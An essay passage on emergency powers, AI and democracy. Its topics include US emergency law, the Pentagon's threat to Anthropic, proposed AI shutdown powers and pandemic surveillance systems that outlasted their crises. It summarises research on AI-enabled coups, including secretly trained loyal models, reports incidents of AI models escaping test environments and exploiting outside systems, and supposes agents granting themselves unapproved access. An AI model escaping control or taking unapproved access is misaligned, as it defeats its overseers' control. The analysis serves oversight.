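Article 16 of the French constitution, for example, lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances demand if a grave and immediate threat has interrupted the normal working of the state. The president must first consult the prime minister, the heads of both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Council, but doesn't need their agreement. Parliament then meets automatically, and the president cannot dissolve the lower house. Charles de Gaulle used Article 16 in April 1961, when a group of generals seized Algiers. Their revolt collapsed within days,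 but de Gaulle kept the powers until the end of September. Since a 2008 reform, 60 members of either house can ask the Constitutional Council, after 30 days of emergency powers, whether the conditions for them still hold.

### Emergency law in the United States

The US Constitution has few provisions for emergencies. Congress has instead written emergency powers into well over a hundred ordinary laws, on subjects from public health to military construction. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can use these powers by declaring an emergency and naming the laws he or she intends to use. The Act does not define an emergency, and Congress does not have to approve the declaration. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

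Congress can vote to end an emergency at any time, but the president can veto that vote, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A president with the support of just over a third of one house can therefore keep an emergency going. In 2019 Congress refused to pay for most of President Trump's wall on the Mexican border, so Trump declared an emergency to pay for it with military construction money. Both houses voted to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed their resolution. Under a rule proposed by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, which *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* calls a "supermajoritarian escalator", the legislature would instead have to keep voting to continue the emergency, with a larger majority each time, so that a shrinking minority could end it.

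American courts can also intervene. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. But judges are often reluctant to question a president's judgement that an emergency exists.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared an energy emergency, saying that the United States had too little energy. Three days later, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would use the declaration to speed up approval of power plants for AI data centres. In February the Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending the emergency. In April the Interior Department cut some environmental reviews, which could take two years, to 28 days at most.

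No sudden disaster preceded this declaration. American oil and gas output was near record levels, and officials had been able to foresee the demand from data centres for years. The emergency also helped AI developers, because faster permits mean more electricity for training and running models. A future president who declared an emergency after a real shock, such as a heatwave that overloaded the grid, could use the same laws for the same purpose.

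The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before any others. The president can use most of the Act's powers without declaring an emergency, by finding that the order serves national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include disaster response. In March 2020 President Trump used the Act to make General Motors build ventilators. In October 2023 President Biden used a different part of it, which lets the government demand information from industry, to make AI developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act has therefore already been used to oversee AI, but a later president can easily cancel oversight created this way.

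### Do emergencies damage democracy?

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75 per cent. Both versions cover the same years and the same number of countries, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

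Both figures are relative increases. If 4 per cent of democracies eroded in an ordinary year (an invented figure), the later estimate would imply 7 per cent in a year with an emergency. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

It is also unclear how much of the erosion the emergencies caused. A leader who already wants to escape democratic limits may declare an emergency to do so. In June 1975 an Indian court annulled the election of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, to parliament. Less than two weeks later, India's president declared an emergency at her request, and the cabinet learned of it the next morning. Gandhi then used the emergency to jail opponents and censor newspapers, but her motive for escaping those limits predated it. In other countries, a war or an economic collapse may weaken democracy directly as well as lead to an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney recognise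 the problem and compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse.

Statistical controls can solve only part of this problem. Researchers can account for wealth, wars and disasters by comparing countries that are similar in those respects, but they can't measure a leader's private intentions. Controlling for earlier democratic decline helps only if the leader had already started to act on those intentions. A better test would use emergencies whose timing no leader could choose.

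COVID-19 comes close to such a test, since it reached nearly every country within a few months. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, surveyed more than a hundred countries early in the pandemic. They found many legal limits on executives, contrary to older theories that executives face few in an emergency. Courts insisted that governments follow the correct procedure for invoking an emergency, and weighed restrictions on people's rights against the danger to health. In some countries, courts ordered the government to do more about the virus. Legislatures supervised the response and often passed new laws for it, and regional governments resisted national decisions.

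The survey recorded whether anyone checked the executive, but it ended too early to show whether democracy declined later. Its results are compatible with those of Lührmann and Rooney, because emergencies could help a few determined leaders weaken democracy while courts and legislatures still check the executive in most countries.

Ginsburg and Versteeg think the older theories were based on security crises, in which a few people hold the important information and have to act quickly. A pandemic moves more slowly, the information is scattered, and the national government needs local ones to carry out its policies. This gives other institutions time and bargaining power. A drought is similar, but a banking crisis is probably closer to a security crisis, since a handful of officials may have to decide over a weekend which banks to save.

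Advanced AI could make a pandemic more like a security crisis. A national government with capable AI agents could collect information directly from thousands of hospitals, and issue and enforce individual quarantine orders without relying on mayors or local health officers. It might handle the disease better, but local governments would lose some of the power to resist the national government that Ginsburg and Versteeg observed.

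### Public opinion and the backlash against governors

Voters could also restrain a leader, unless fear makes them want a stronger one. Lowande and Rogowski (2021), in *Executive Power in Crisis*, tested this during the pandemic by asking more than 8,000 American adults to judge policies for dealing with COVID-19. Whether people were told that the president had acted alone or that Congress had passed a law made no difference to their judgements. People in areas with more severe outbreaks were no more tolerant of a president acting alone than people elsewhere. Party and ideology predicted their views much better.

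The paper suggests that political division can protect against a power grab, because people won't give more authority to a president from the other party. However, the experiment found no penalty for going around Congress. An earlier study, done in ordinary times, found that people thought less of presidential candidates who proposed to act alone, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that the pandemic removed this penalty. More worryingly, most people in the pandemic survey supported or didn't mind suspending Congress or delaying the 2020 presidential election.

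Legislators objected more strongly than the public, at least in the American states. All fifty governors took sweeping emergency measures during the pandemic, and many closed businesses or told people to stay at home. In 2021 legislators in 45 states proposed more than 300 measures to limit such powers, according to Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022). Governors lost some of their powers in sixteen states, which have about 43 per cent of the American population, according to Schwab's *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*. In fifteen of them the legislature changed the law, and in Michigan a court reduced the governor's powers at the legislature's request. In some states a governor's emergency declaration now expires after as little as ten days unless the legislature extends it. Pennsylvania's legislature could not override its governor's vetoes, so it proposed a constitutional amendment, which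 voters approved.

These changes suggest that emergency powers do not always grow. Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks the changes went too far. In Kentucky, for example, a governor dealing with tornado damage has thirty days before the part-time legislature must meet and approve an extension. Schwab would prefer rules that call the legislature into session automatically and let it change individual orders without ending the whole response. The same choice will arise with AI. A strict limit makes it harder for a governor to abuse emergency powers, but could also interrupt the response to a cyberattack that lasted longer than the limit.

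The backlash did not extend to the president's emergency powers, which matter more for advanced AI because the president commands the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Congress has not changed the rule that lets a president veto a resolution to end an emergency.

### Replacing officials who might refuse

Even a leader with emergency powers needs other people to carry out orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly's members demanded it, so the outcome depended on whether they could meet. Some commanders and soldiers held back from carrying out orders to clear the building, and protesters blocked others. Within three hours, 190 of the 300 members had voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.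 When the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later, it gave part of the credit to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had been slow to act.

AI could weaken the protection that comes from a president's reliance on other people. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limits constrained every earlier expansion of presidential power, and that AI removes them. A president cannot read every file or direct every official in person, so the work has to pass through people who may delay, object, resign or call a journalist. AI agents could do much of that work without any of these people finding out.

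*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him or her personally. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a system to serve one person's interests, and a government might buy the system without noticing. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons.

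A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, each of whom has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or leaking it, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. (These figures are invented, and they treat each official's decision as independent.) Then

chance that the order succeeds = 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If AI agents that always obey replace 90 of the officials, leaving ten people, the chance that the order succeeds rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If all the agents instead run on one model that refuses the order with probability q, the chance is 0.82 × (1 − q). The model would have to refuse about 84 per cent of the time to protect people as well as the 90 officials did. A model that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than the officials, but because all the agents share it, anyone who could change its training could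 remove the safeguard at once.

Real officials' decisions depend on what other officials do. One public refusal may give others the courage to refuse, but most people will obey if everyone else does. The calculation therefore understates both how quickly human resistance can grow and how completely it can fail.

Surveillance is probably the easiest of these jobs to automate. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of some 16 million. At the same ratio, the United States would need nearly 2 million. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) warned that AI could do such work "automatically and at massive scale". He pointed out that the US government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Someone still has to combine these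 scattered records into a picture of each person's life, and AI can do that for millions of people.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI would make coups much easier in the near future. Many jobs that matter in a coup, such as surrounding a parliament, still require soldiers. Laws often require a particular official to sign a decision, and an agency can't replace its staff overnight. Human officials are also often a poor safeguard. The Stasi had no trouble finding staff, and the officials who carried out Indira Gandhi's emergency mostly obeyed. Officials' ability to resist a tyrant's illegal orders also lets them obstruct an elected government's lawful ones. AI may also help those who oversee the executive, for example by letting a small parliamentary committee search millions of documents.

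These objections are strongest if automation is slow and other institutions get access to the same systems. A pandemic could weaken both conditions. If a third of an agency's staff were ill, its managers would have a good reason to hand their work to AI agents within weeks, and might not consider that they were replacing people who could refuse orders. A later president who wanted to abuse the agency would find the AI agents already in place.

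Developers can train a model to refuse illegal or dangerous requests, or forbid certain uses in their contracts. A government might then try to use emergency law against the developer.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, threatened to do this to Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened, mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

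Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official told reporters the Act would make Anthropic allow military use "if they want to or not".

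Anthropic refused two days later. Amodei publicly called the two threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other Claude as essential to it. The government chose the supply-chain label. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

No court has decided whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to comply. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. An order to supply the existing model on different terms would be fairly similar to an order for ventilators. An order to train a new model without safeguards would be harder to defend, because it would make the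 company design a product it did not sell. The court found that Anthropic could neither enforce the two restrictions technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model, so changing the contract might have been enough to lift them.

Court challenges to the supply-chain label had mixed results. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026). On 27 August, her final ruling held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second label, which the Pentagon had applied under a different law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*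 (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider Claude a security risk in its systems.

Many people would agree with the Pentagon that the government should make military decisions, because an elected government answers to voters for how it uses its weapons and a company doesn't. Letting a developer veto those decisions would itself concentrate power. Amodei agreed that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. Ending the contract would have settled the disagreement without forcing the company to do anything. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim also objected to the threat, arguing in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress meant the Act for emergencies and the protection of national security.

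The dispute did not begin with a pandemic, a financial crisis or a declared emergency. The war on Iran began the day after the deadline, but the court's account does not link the war to the threat. The dispute still shows that officials see emergency law as a way to overcome a developer's refusal. In a real emergency, a company would find it harder to refuse in public, and courts might side with the government more often. Lowande and Rogowski cite research finding that American courts are more likely to uphold a president's actions during major wars.

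The government also had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. One developer's refusal therefore protects people only if its rivals also refuse or have much weaker models. Forcing a company to cooperate would matter most if that company were far ahead of its rivals.

During a pandemic, a government might instead demand that a developer remove its safeguards against helping with biological weapons so that vaccine researchers could work faster. A small incident from 2025 suggests that governments would often not need to force developers to help. The ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

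### Emergency powers to shut AI down

In late 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for emergency powers over AI developers for nearly the opposite reason. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the governor's September order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In it, Newsom asked experts to consider a shutdown power but did not create one. Their recommendations came out on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), based on the governor's announcement, links the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

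Bills sought by Governor Newsom would let California order the shutdown of an AI system that posed an imminent danger if its developer could not or would not contain it (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom wants legislators to pass the bills before he leaves office in January, but in late November he still needed their leaders' support before calling a special session (Focal News, 2026, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*).

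In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members arrive in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Before the midterm elections, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

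Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech in early December. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that this had no legal effect, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders was asking Congress to pass an ordinary law that would pause advanced AI, permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a new cabinet department to police the industry. His bill has been in a Senate committee since September, and he plans to reintroduce it in January.

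*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) argues more broadly that presidents have often tried to turn powers meant for extraordinary crises into unlimited authority. The libertarian Cato Institute published both pieces, but the use of emergency powers for the border wall and energy gives people of other political views reason to share the concern.

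In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin found that the administration had used a national-security label to punish a critic. A president with the power to shut down any frontier model could threaten a company in the same way, or shut down a rival's system while federal agencies kept using their own. But passing an ordinary law or holding a full trial could take months, and an AI system breaking into hospitals or power companies might do most of its damage within days.

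A short shutdown of an AI system can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, that switching it off would prevent the disaster, and that each day without it costs its users $500 million. The expected loss from leaving it on is $10 billion, so a shutdown is worth the cost for up to 20 days. Officials would need better evidence to justify a longer one. This supports a shutdown power that expires quickly unless a court or legislature agrees to extend it, as emergency powers do under the stricter of the new limits on governors.

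California would need such a limit more than most states. Its Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) found that the governor could spend an essentially unlimited amount on emergencies with very little oversight, and that legislators often received little information about where the money went. California was not among the sixteen states that cut their governors' powers after COVID-19.

A shutdown order also works only if the developer controls every copy of the system. It could not stop an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, or a copy that thieves had taken abroad. Shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and power companies relied on could cause deaths, particularly during a pandemic, when those organisations would have few spare staff to take over its work.

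## Emergency systems that stay in place

Institutions can come to rely on a system during an emergency and still depend on it afterwards. In March 2020 the American software company Palantir offered to help England's National Health Service (NHS) manage its COVID-19 data for £1. It now runs a data platform for the NHS under a contract worth up to £330 million. But many of the contact-tracing apps that governments launched in 2020 have closed. If a government hastily adopts AI in a crisis, the harm will depend partly on whether it can remove the system later.

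### Why temporary measures last

Once an organisation has paid for a system, its managers may keep it to avoid admitting that they wasted the money. Keeping it may also be sensible, since running an existing system is often cheaper than replacing it. Staff already know how to use it, and other software may rely on its data.

Suppliers and agencies also gain from keeping an emergency system. A supplier earns fees and learns what the customer needs, which helps it win the next contract. An agency may gain staff, a budget or access to information. People find new uses for the information. For example, a record of who met whom during an epidemic could help a detective find a witness.

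Removing a safeguard is also politically risky. Suppose a monitoring system costs £50 million a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of preventing a £1 billion disaster. Its expected benefit is £10 million a year, so the public would be better off without it. But a minister who closed it would get little credit for the saving and most of the blame if the disaster happened.

### The ratchet argument

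In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known argument that crises leave permanent changes. He argued that government expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its former size, so each crisis works like a ratchet. His encyclopedia entry *Government Growth* reports that American government spending rose from 7.5 per cent of the economy in 1913 to 12.1 per cent in 1920, after the First World War. Powers can also last in laws and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Higgs also thinks that crises change what people expect of government, which makes them readier to accept similar measures in peacetime.

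The economist Tyler Cowen objected that government would mostly have grown anyway. Sweden fought in neither world war but built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Higgs's own table supports Cowen, since Swedish spending hardly changed between 1913 and 1920 and then nearly doubled as a share of the economy between 1960 and 1980, in peacetime. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2014) that the Second World War had raised Swedish spending by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States, so Sweden had not escaped the crisis. Cowen answered that spending had then returned to its earlier trend. Higgs joined in, complaining that the discussion had little to do with his actual claim.

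Lawyers' main criticism is that the theory doesn't explain why powers can rise but not fall. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) argue that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do. In a later reply to a critic, they add that people may keep a measure because they learned something from the crisis. The attacks of September 2001 showed that terrorists could kill thousands, so voters had reason to accept more security than before.

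The pressures described above partly explain why emergency systems stay in place, but they are stronger for some measures than for others. Responses to COVID-19 can be compared because many governments adopted similar tools at about the same time and then treated them differently.

### Tracing contacts in Singapore and Israel

Singapore launched an app called TraceTogether in March 2020, and later handed out small tokens that did the same job. The devices exchanged coded signals when they were near each other, and each kept its own record of these encounters for 25 days. People who caught Covid-19 uploaded their records so that officials could find the people they had been near.

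Police in Singapore asked for data from TraceTogether, the contact tracing programme, while investigating a murder in May 2020, but it was of no use. In June the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the data would be used "purely for contact tracing, period", according to MustShareNews. In January 2021 the government disclosed that police had access to the data, and Balakrishnan said he had not thought of the criminal procedure law when he made the promise. Fortune (2021) reported that the government made a rare apology but decided to let police keep their access. In Bloomberg's *Singapore Used Contact Tracing Data in Case Involving Murder* (2021), the home affairs minister asks people to imagine how a victim's family would react if police had chosen not to look.

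Parliament then limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, such as terrorism and kidnapping. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a notice from Singapore's digital ministry, explains that officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, and that the government had to delete it after the pandemic. The public mostly went along with this. Balakrishnan (2021), in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, told parliament that the programme had reached about 92 per cent of people over six, and that only 1,155 had asked to leave. (Others may simply have switched the app off.)

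The government shut the system down in January 2024, nearly two years after most venues stopped requiring it. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), officials dismantled the servers and deleted all personal tracing data except the records from the murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

Israel traced COVID-19 infections with an existing counterterrorism database. Its security service, the Shin Bet, had spent nearly two decades collecting the data from phone companies, including the locations of phones. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* reports that the Shin Bet started using the database to trace infections around 8 March 2020, about a week before the government authorised it. People did not have to install anything and could not opt out.

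In April the Supreme Court told the government to get a proper law, which parliament passed in July. Each authorisation could last only 21 days, but Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) describes the renewals as effectively automatic. The law was due to expire in January 2021, but parliament dissolved in December after failing to pass a budget, and a constitutional rule then extended every law that was about to lapse. Judges later noted that about 40 per cent of the tool's isolation messages had proved unjustified. For example, it had treated people on different floors of a building as close contacts.

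On 1 March 2021 the court restricted the tracking to patients who refused to help human investigators. The judges feared that a temporary measure was slowly becoming permanent, according to *Israel's Supreme Court curbs use of phone tracking for Covid-19 carriers* (Reuters, 2021). They left the law in force, but *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking* (Ravia and Hammer, 2021) reports that a parliamentary committee stopped the tracking later that month. The law expired in July. When omicron appeared in November, the government revived the tracking under emergency regulations, and the court allowed it. The government dropped the tracking after five days because too few members of parliament supported it.

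The Shin Bet had built the database for other reasons and kept it when the programme closed, so the government could restart the tracking within days.

### Red codes for bank depositors

China's health codes directly controlled people's movements. Each person's phone displayed a coloured code, and a red one barred them from public places and transport. In spring 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. Customers who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that their codes had turned red, even though they had followed the epidemic rules.

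City investigators found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were outside the province. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reported that two senior officials in the city's epidemic command centre made the decision and had three others carry it out. The city dismissed one of the five, demoted another and gave the rest formal demerits. The following month, the news site Sixth Tone reported that depositors' codes were still turning red.

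The five people needed no new law or technology to do this because the system could already restrict anyone's movements. They broke the rules, but the software didn't stop them. The misuse was easier to expose than it would have been with a hidden score, because the depositors saw the code on their own phones and their complaints led to the investigation.

China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022 and let local officials decide what to do with the data. Wuxi said it had deleted a billion pieces of COVID-19 data and shut 40 apps, according to Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data*. Cai reported in *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code* that Guangdong had also announced a deletion, while some other regions planned to use their data for digital government. Shanghai said it would turn its health code into a permanent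 city code, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Messy Afterlife of China's Covid Data* (2023). Outsiders have little way to check whether any of these governments kept copies.

### From £1 to £330 million

Palantir was interested in NHS data before the pandemic. After a dinner with Palantir, the chair of NHS England invited the company's ideas for organising the health service's data (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2021). Palantir's £1 offer in March 2020 brought its software into the NHS, where officials used it to plan supplies of protective equipment and vaccines. The price rose to about £1 million in July and, in December, to £23 million for two years, according to Digital Health's *Palantir’s road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023).

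The news site openDemocracy sued over the December deal. In March 2021 the government promised to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond COVID-19, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *openDemocracy sues UK govt. over secretive £23m NHS data deal with Palantir*. In June 2023 NHS England signed a further 12-month contract to keep the pandemic products running until a new platform was ready. That November a group led by Palantir won the contract for the new platform, which links patient and hospital data across the NHS.

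Palantir won this contract in a competition, so its emergency work didn't necessarily decide the outcome. But when it bid, its software was already in use and it had three years' experience of what the NHS wanted.

NHS England had committed to only the first three years of its contract with Palantir, which end in March 2027, according to its *Contract explainer*. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee called Britain's reliance on Palantir an "unacceptable point of weakness" and urged ministers to use the break clause (Reuters, *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness*, 2026). Ministers instead extended the contract by two years. The health minister James Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026). The search for a new supplier will begin in the second half of 2027 and take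 about 18 months.

A government review had reportedly found it impractical to replace Palantir in the four months that remained. Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, objects that the contract requires Palantir to support the platform for up to 24 months after termination. Ministers could therefore have ended the contract without immediately switching the platform off.

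If choosing a supplier takes 18 months, the NHS had to start by September 2025 to have one ready for March 2027. It could run short of time again before the extension ends. A search that begins in July 2027 would finish around January 2029, about two months before the end of the extension, and one that begins in December 2027 would finish after it. Moving the data would take additional time.

The platform may be worth keeping, but the evidence is thin. Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* says NHS England has conceded that it can't say whether the platform caused the improvements reported by hospitals using it, because it had not controlled for other factors.

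### What made the difference

Other governments closed their systems with less trouble. Norway's first tracing app stored people's locations centrally. In June 2020, two months after its launch, the data-protection authority threatened to ban it, and the public health institute stopped using it and deleted the data. With Germany's Corona-Warn-App, phones exchanged random codes and stored them locally, so there was no central record of who had met whom. When someone tested positive, other phones checked their stored codes for a match. The government suspended the app in June 2023.

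| System | Who held the data | What limited or ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's TraceTogether | Users' devices, plus the government for uploaded records | A 2021 law and a minister's decision in 2024 | Records from one murder case |
| Israel's phone tracking | The Shin Bet | A court ruling, then parliament | The original database |
| China's health codes | Mostly local governments | The end of zero-COVID | Varied by region |
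| Norway's first app | The public health institute | The data-protection authority | Nothing, according to the institute |
| Germany's Corona-Warn-App | Users' phones | A government decision | No central record of contacts |
| The NHS data platform | The NHS, using Palantir's software | Nothing yet; the contract ends in 2029 | The whole platform |

Decentralised design gave the most reliable protection against new uses of data. Germany also had a privately built app called Luca, which recorded visits to bars and restaurants and let health offices unlock the records. In late 2021 police in Mainz obtained data from Luca to find witnesses to a death, although German law forbade this. The decentralised Corona-Warn-App held no similar list that police could have obtained.

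Courts and regulators helped when they acted while the system was still running, but Israel's judges limited the tracking without ending it. Public refusal mattered less than one might expect. Singaporeans were angry about police access, yet almost none asked to leave the programme. Politicians had more effect in both countries, and in Singapore the row led to a law with criminal penalties.

The NHS platform has proved much harder to remove than the apps, most likely because other work came to depend on it. None of these protections explains the difference. Once governments lifted their restrictions, nobody needed a tracing app for their work, but hospitals were using the platform for care unrelated to COVID-19. This conclusion rests on a handful of well-known cases, and systems that closed quietly have probably attracted less attention.

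### Whether sunset clauses work

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Early in the pandemic, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt recommended that laws passed in an emergency lapse when it ends (*The State of Emergency Virus*, Verfassungsblog, 2020). *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) treats fixed time limits as best practice.

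The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It kept renewing the other two, one of which let investigators demand business records. The National Security Agency was using that provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, but the public didn't know this until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in June 2013.

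A federal oversight board then found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The provision next came up for renewal in June 2015, and the Senate missed the deadline. Congress restored it a day later but banned the bulk collection. In March 2020 the two houses failed to agree on another renewal, and the provision lapsed. Congress has more readily renewed Section 702, which was enacted in 2008 and allows the government to collect foreigners' messages from American companies. It renewed that power in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

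Renewal doesn't prove that a sunset clause failed, since legislators may have judged the power useful. Vermeule (2008) argues that the test is whether executives receive more authority than rational legislators would give them. But legislators can only judge a power if they know how agencies use it. The 2015 deadline led to reform because the leak and the board's findings came before it, whereas little information was public at earlier deadlines.

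Sunset clauses also mean that a power ends when legislators deadlock, as in 2020, rather than staying in force. In Israel, however, the political collapse that should have let the law lapse extended it instead. Britain's sunset clause did work, and most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expired on schedule in March 2022, after two years. A fixed date probably works best for powers that few people still rely on when it arrives.

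### Undoing an emergency AI system

No government has yet had to remove an advanced AI system that it adopted in a pandemic or financial crisis. The NHS platform is the closest comparison, because AI agents would also become part of an organisation's daily work. If a health ministry used agents during a pandemic to order supplies, assign staff and decide which patients to call first, some of the resulting changes would be hard to reverse.

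- **System permissions.** The agents would need accounts with hospitals, suppliers and banks. Busy staff might grant these one at a time without keeping a full list, so nobody could later be sure of having cancelled them all. Agents that could write software or create accounts might also have given themselves access that no person had approved.
- **Merged databases.** The ministry might combine medical, tax and location records so that the agents could find people at risk. Separating them again would not remove copies held elsewhere. If a developer had trained a model on the records, deleting them would not delete what the model had learned.
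- **Lost staff.** The ministry could cancel the agents' contract in a day, but it might need years to rebuild the teams that they had replaced.

Other uses would be easy to stop. A ministry can withdraw a tool that only drafts letters or summarises reports, because its staff still make the decisions. It can also replace one model with another fairly easily if both connect to its systems in the same way and it has kept its own records of what the agents did. Access that expires every month is easier to cancel than permanent access, though Israel's 21-day authorisations show how readily officials can renew an authorisation without reconsidering it.

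AI might also make it easier to leave a supplier. Agents that can do a day's programming unaided could convert old data and rebuild the connections between systems, which is much of the work of moving to new software. They would be less able to shorten the legal process of choosing a new supplier, and they couldn't replace the knowledge of staff who had left.

If the agents worked well and safely, the ministry would have good reason to keep them. But if someone found a serious fault two years later, the ministry might no longer be able to manage without them. The ministry could reduce that danger by having staff do the work without the agents for a day each month, starting while the people who used to do it still work there.

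## Money trouble at AI developers

A health ministry that runs on AI agents needs the company that supplies them to stay in business. For years, the leading independent developers have spent more than they earned and relied on investors and lenders to cover the difference. A financial crisis could cut off that money, and a developer that runs short has reasons to launch sooner and test less. The AI industry has also borrowed so much that it could cause a financial crisis itself.

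### The size of the boom

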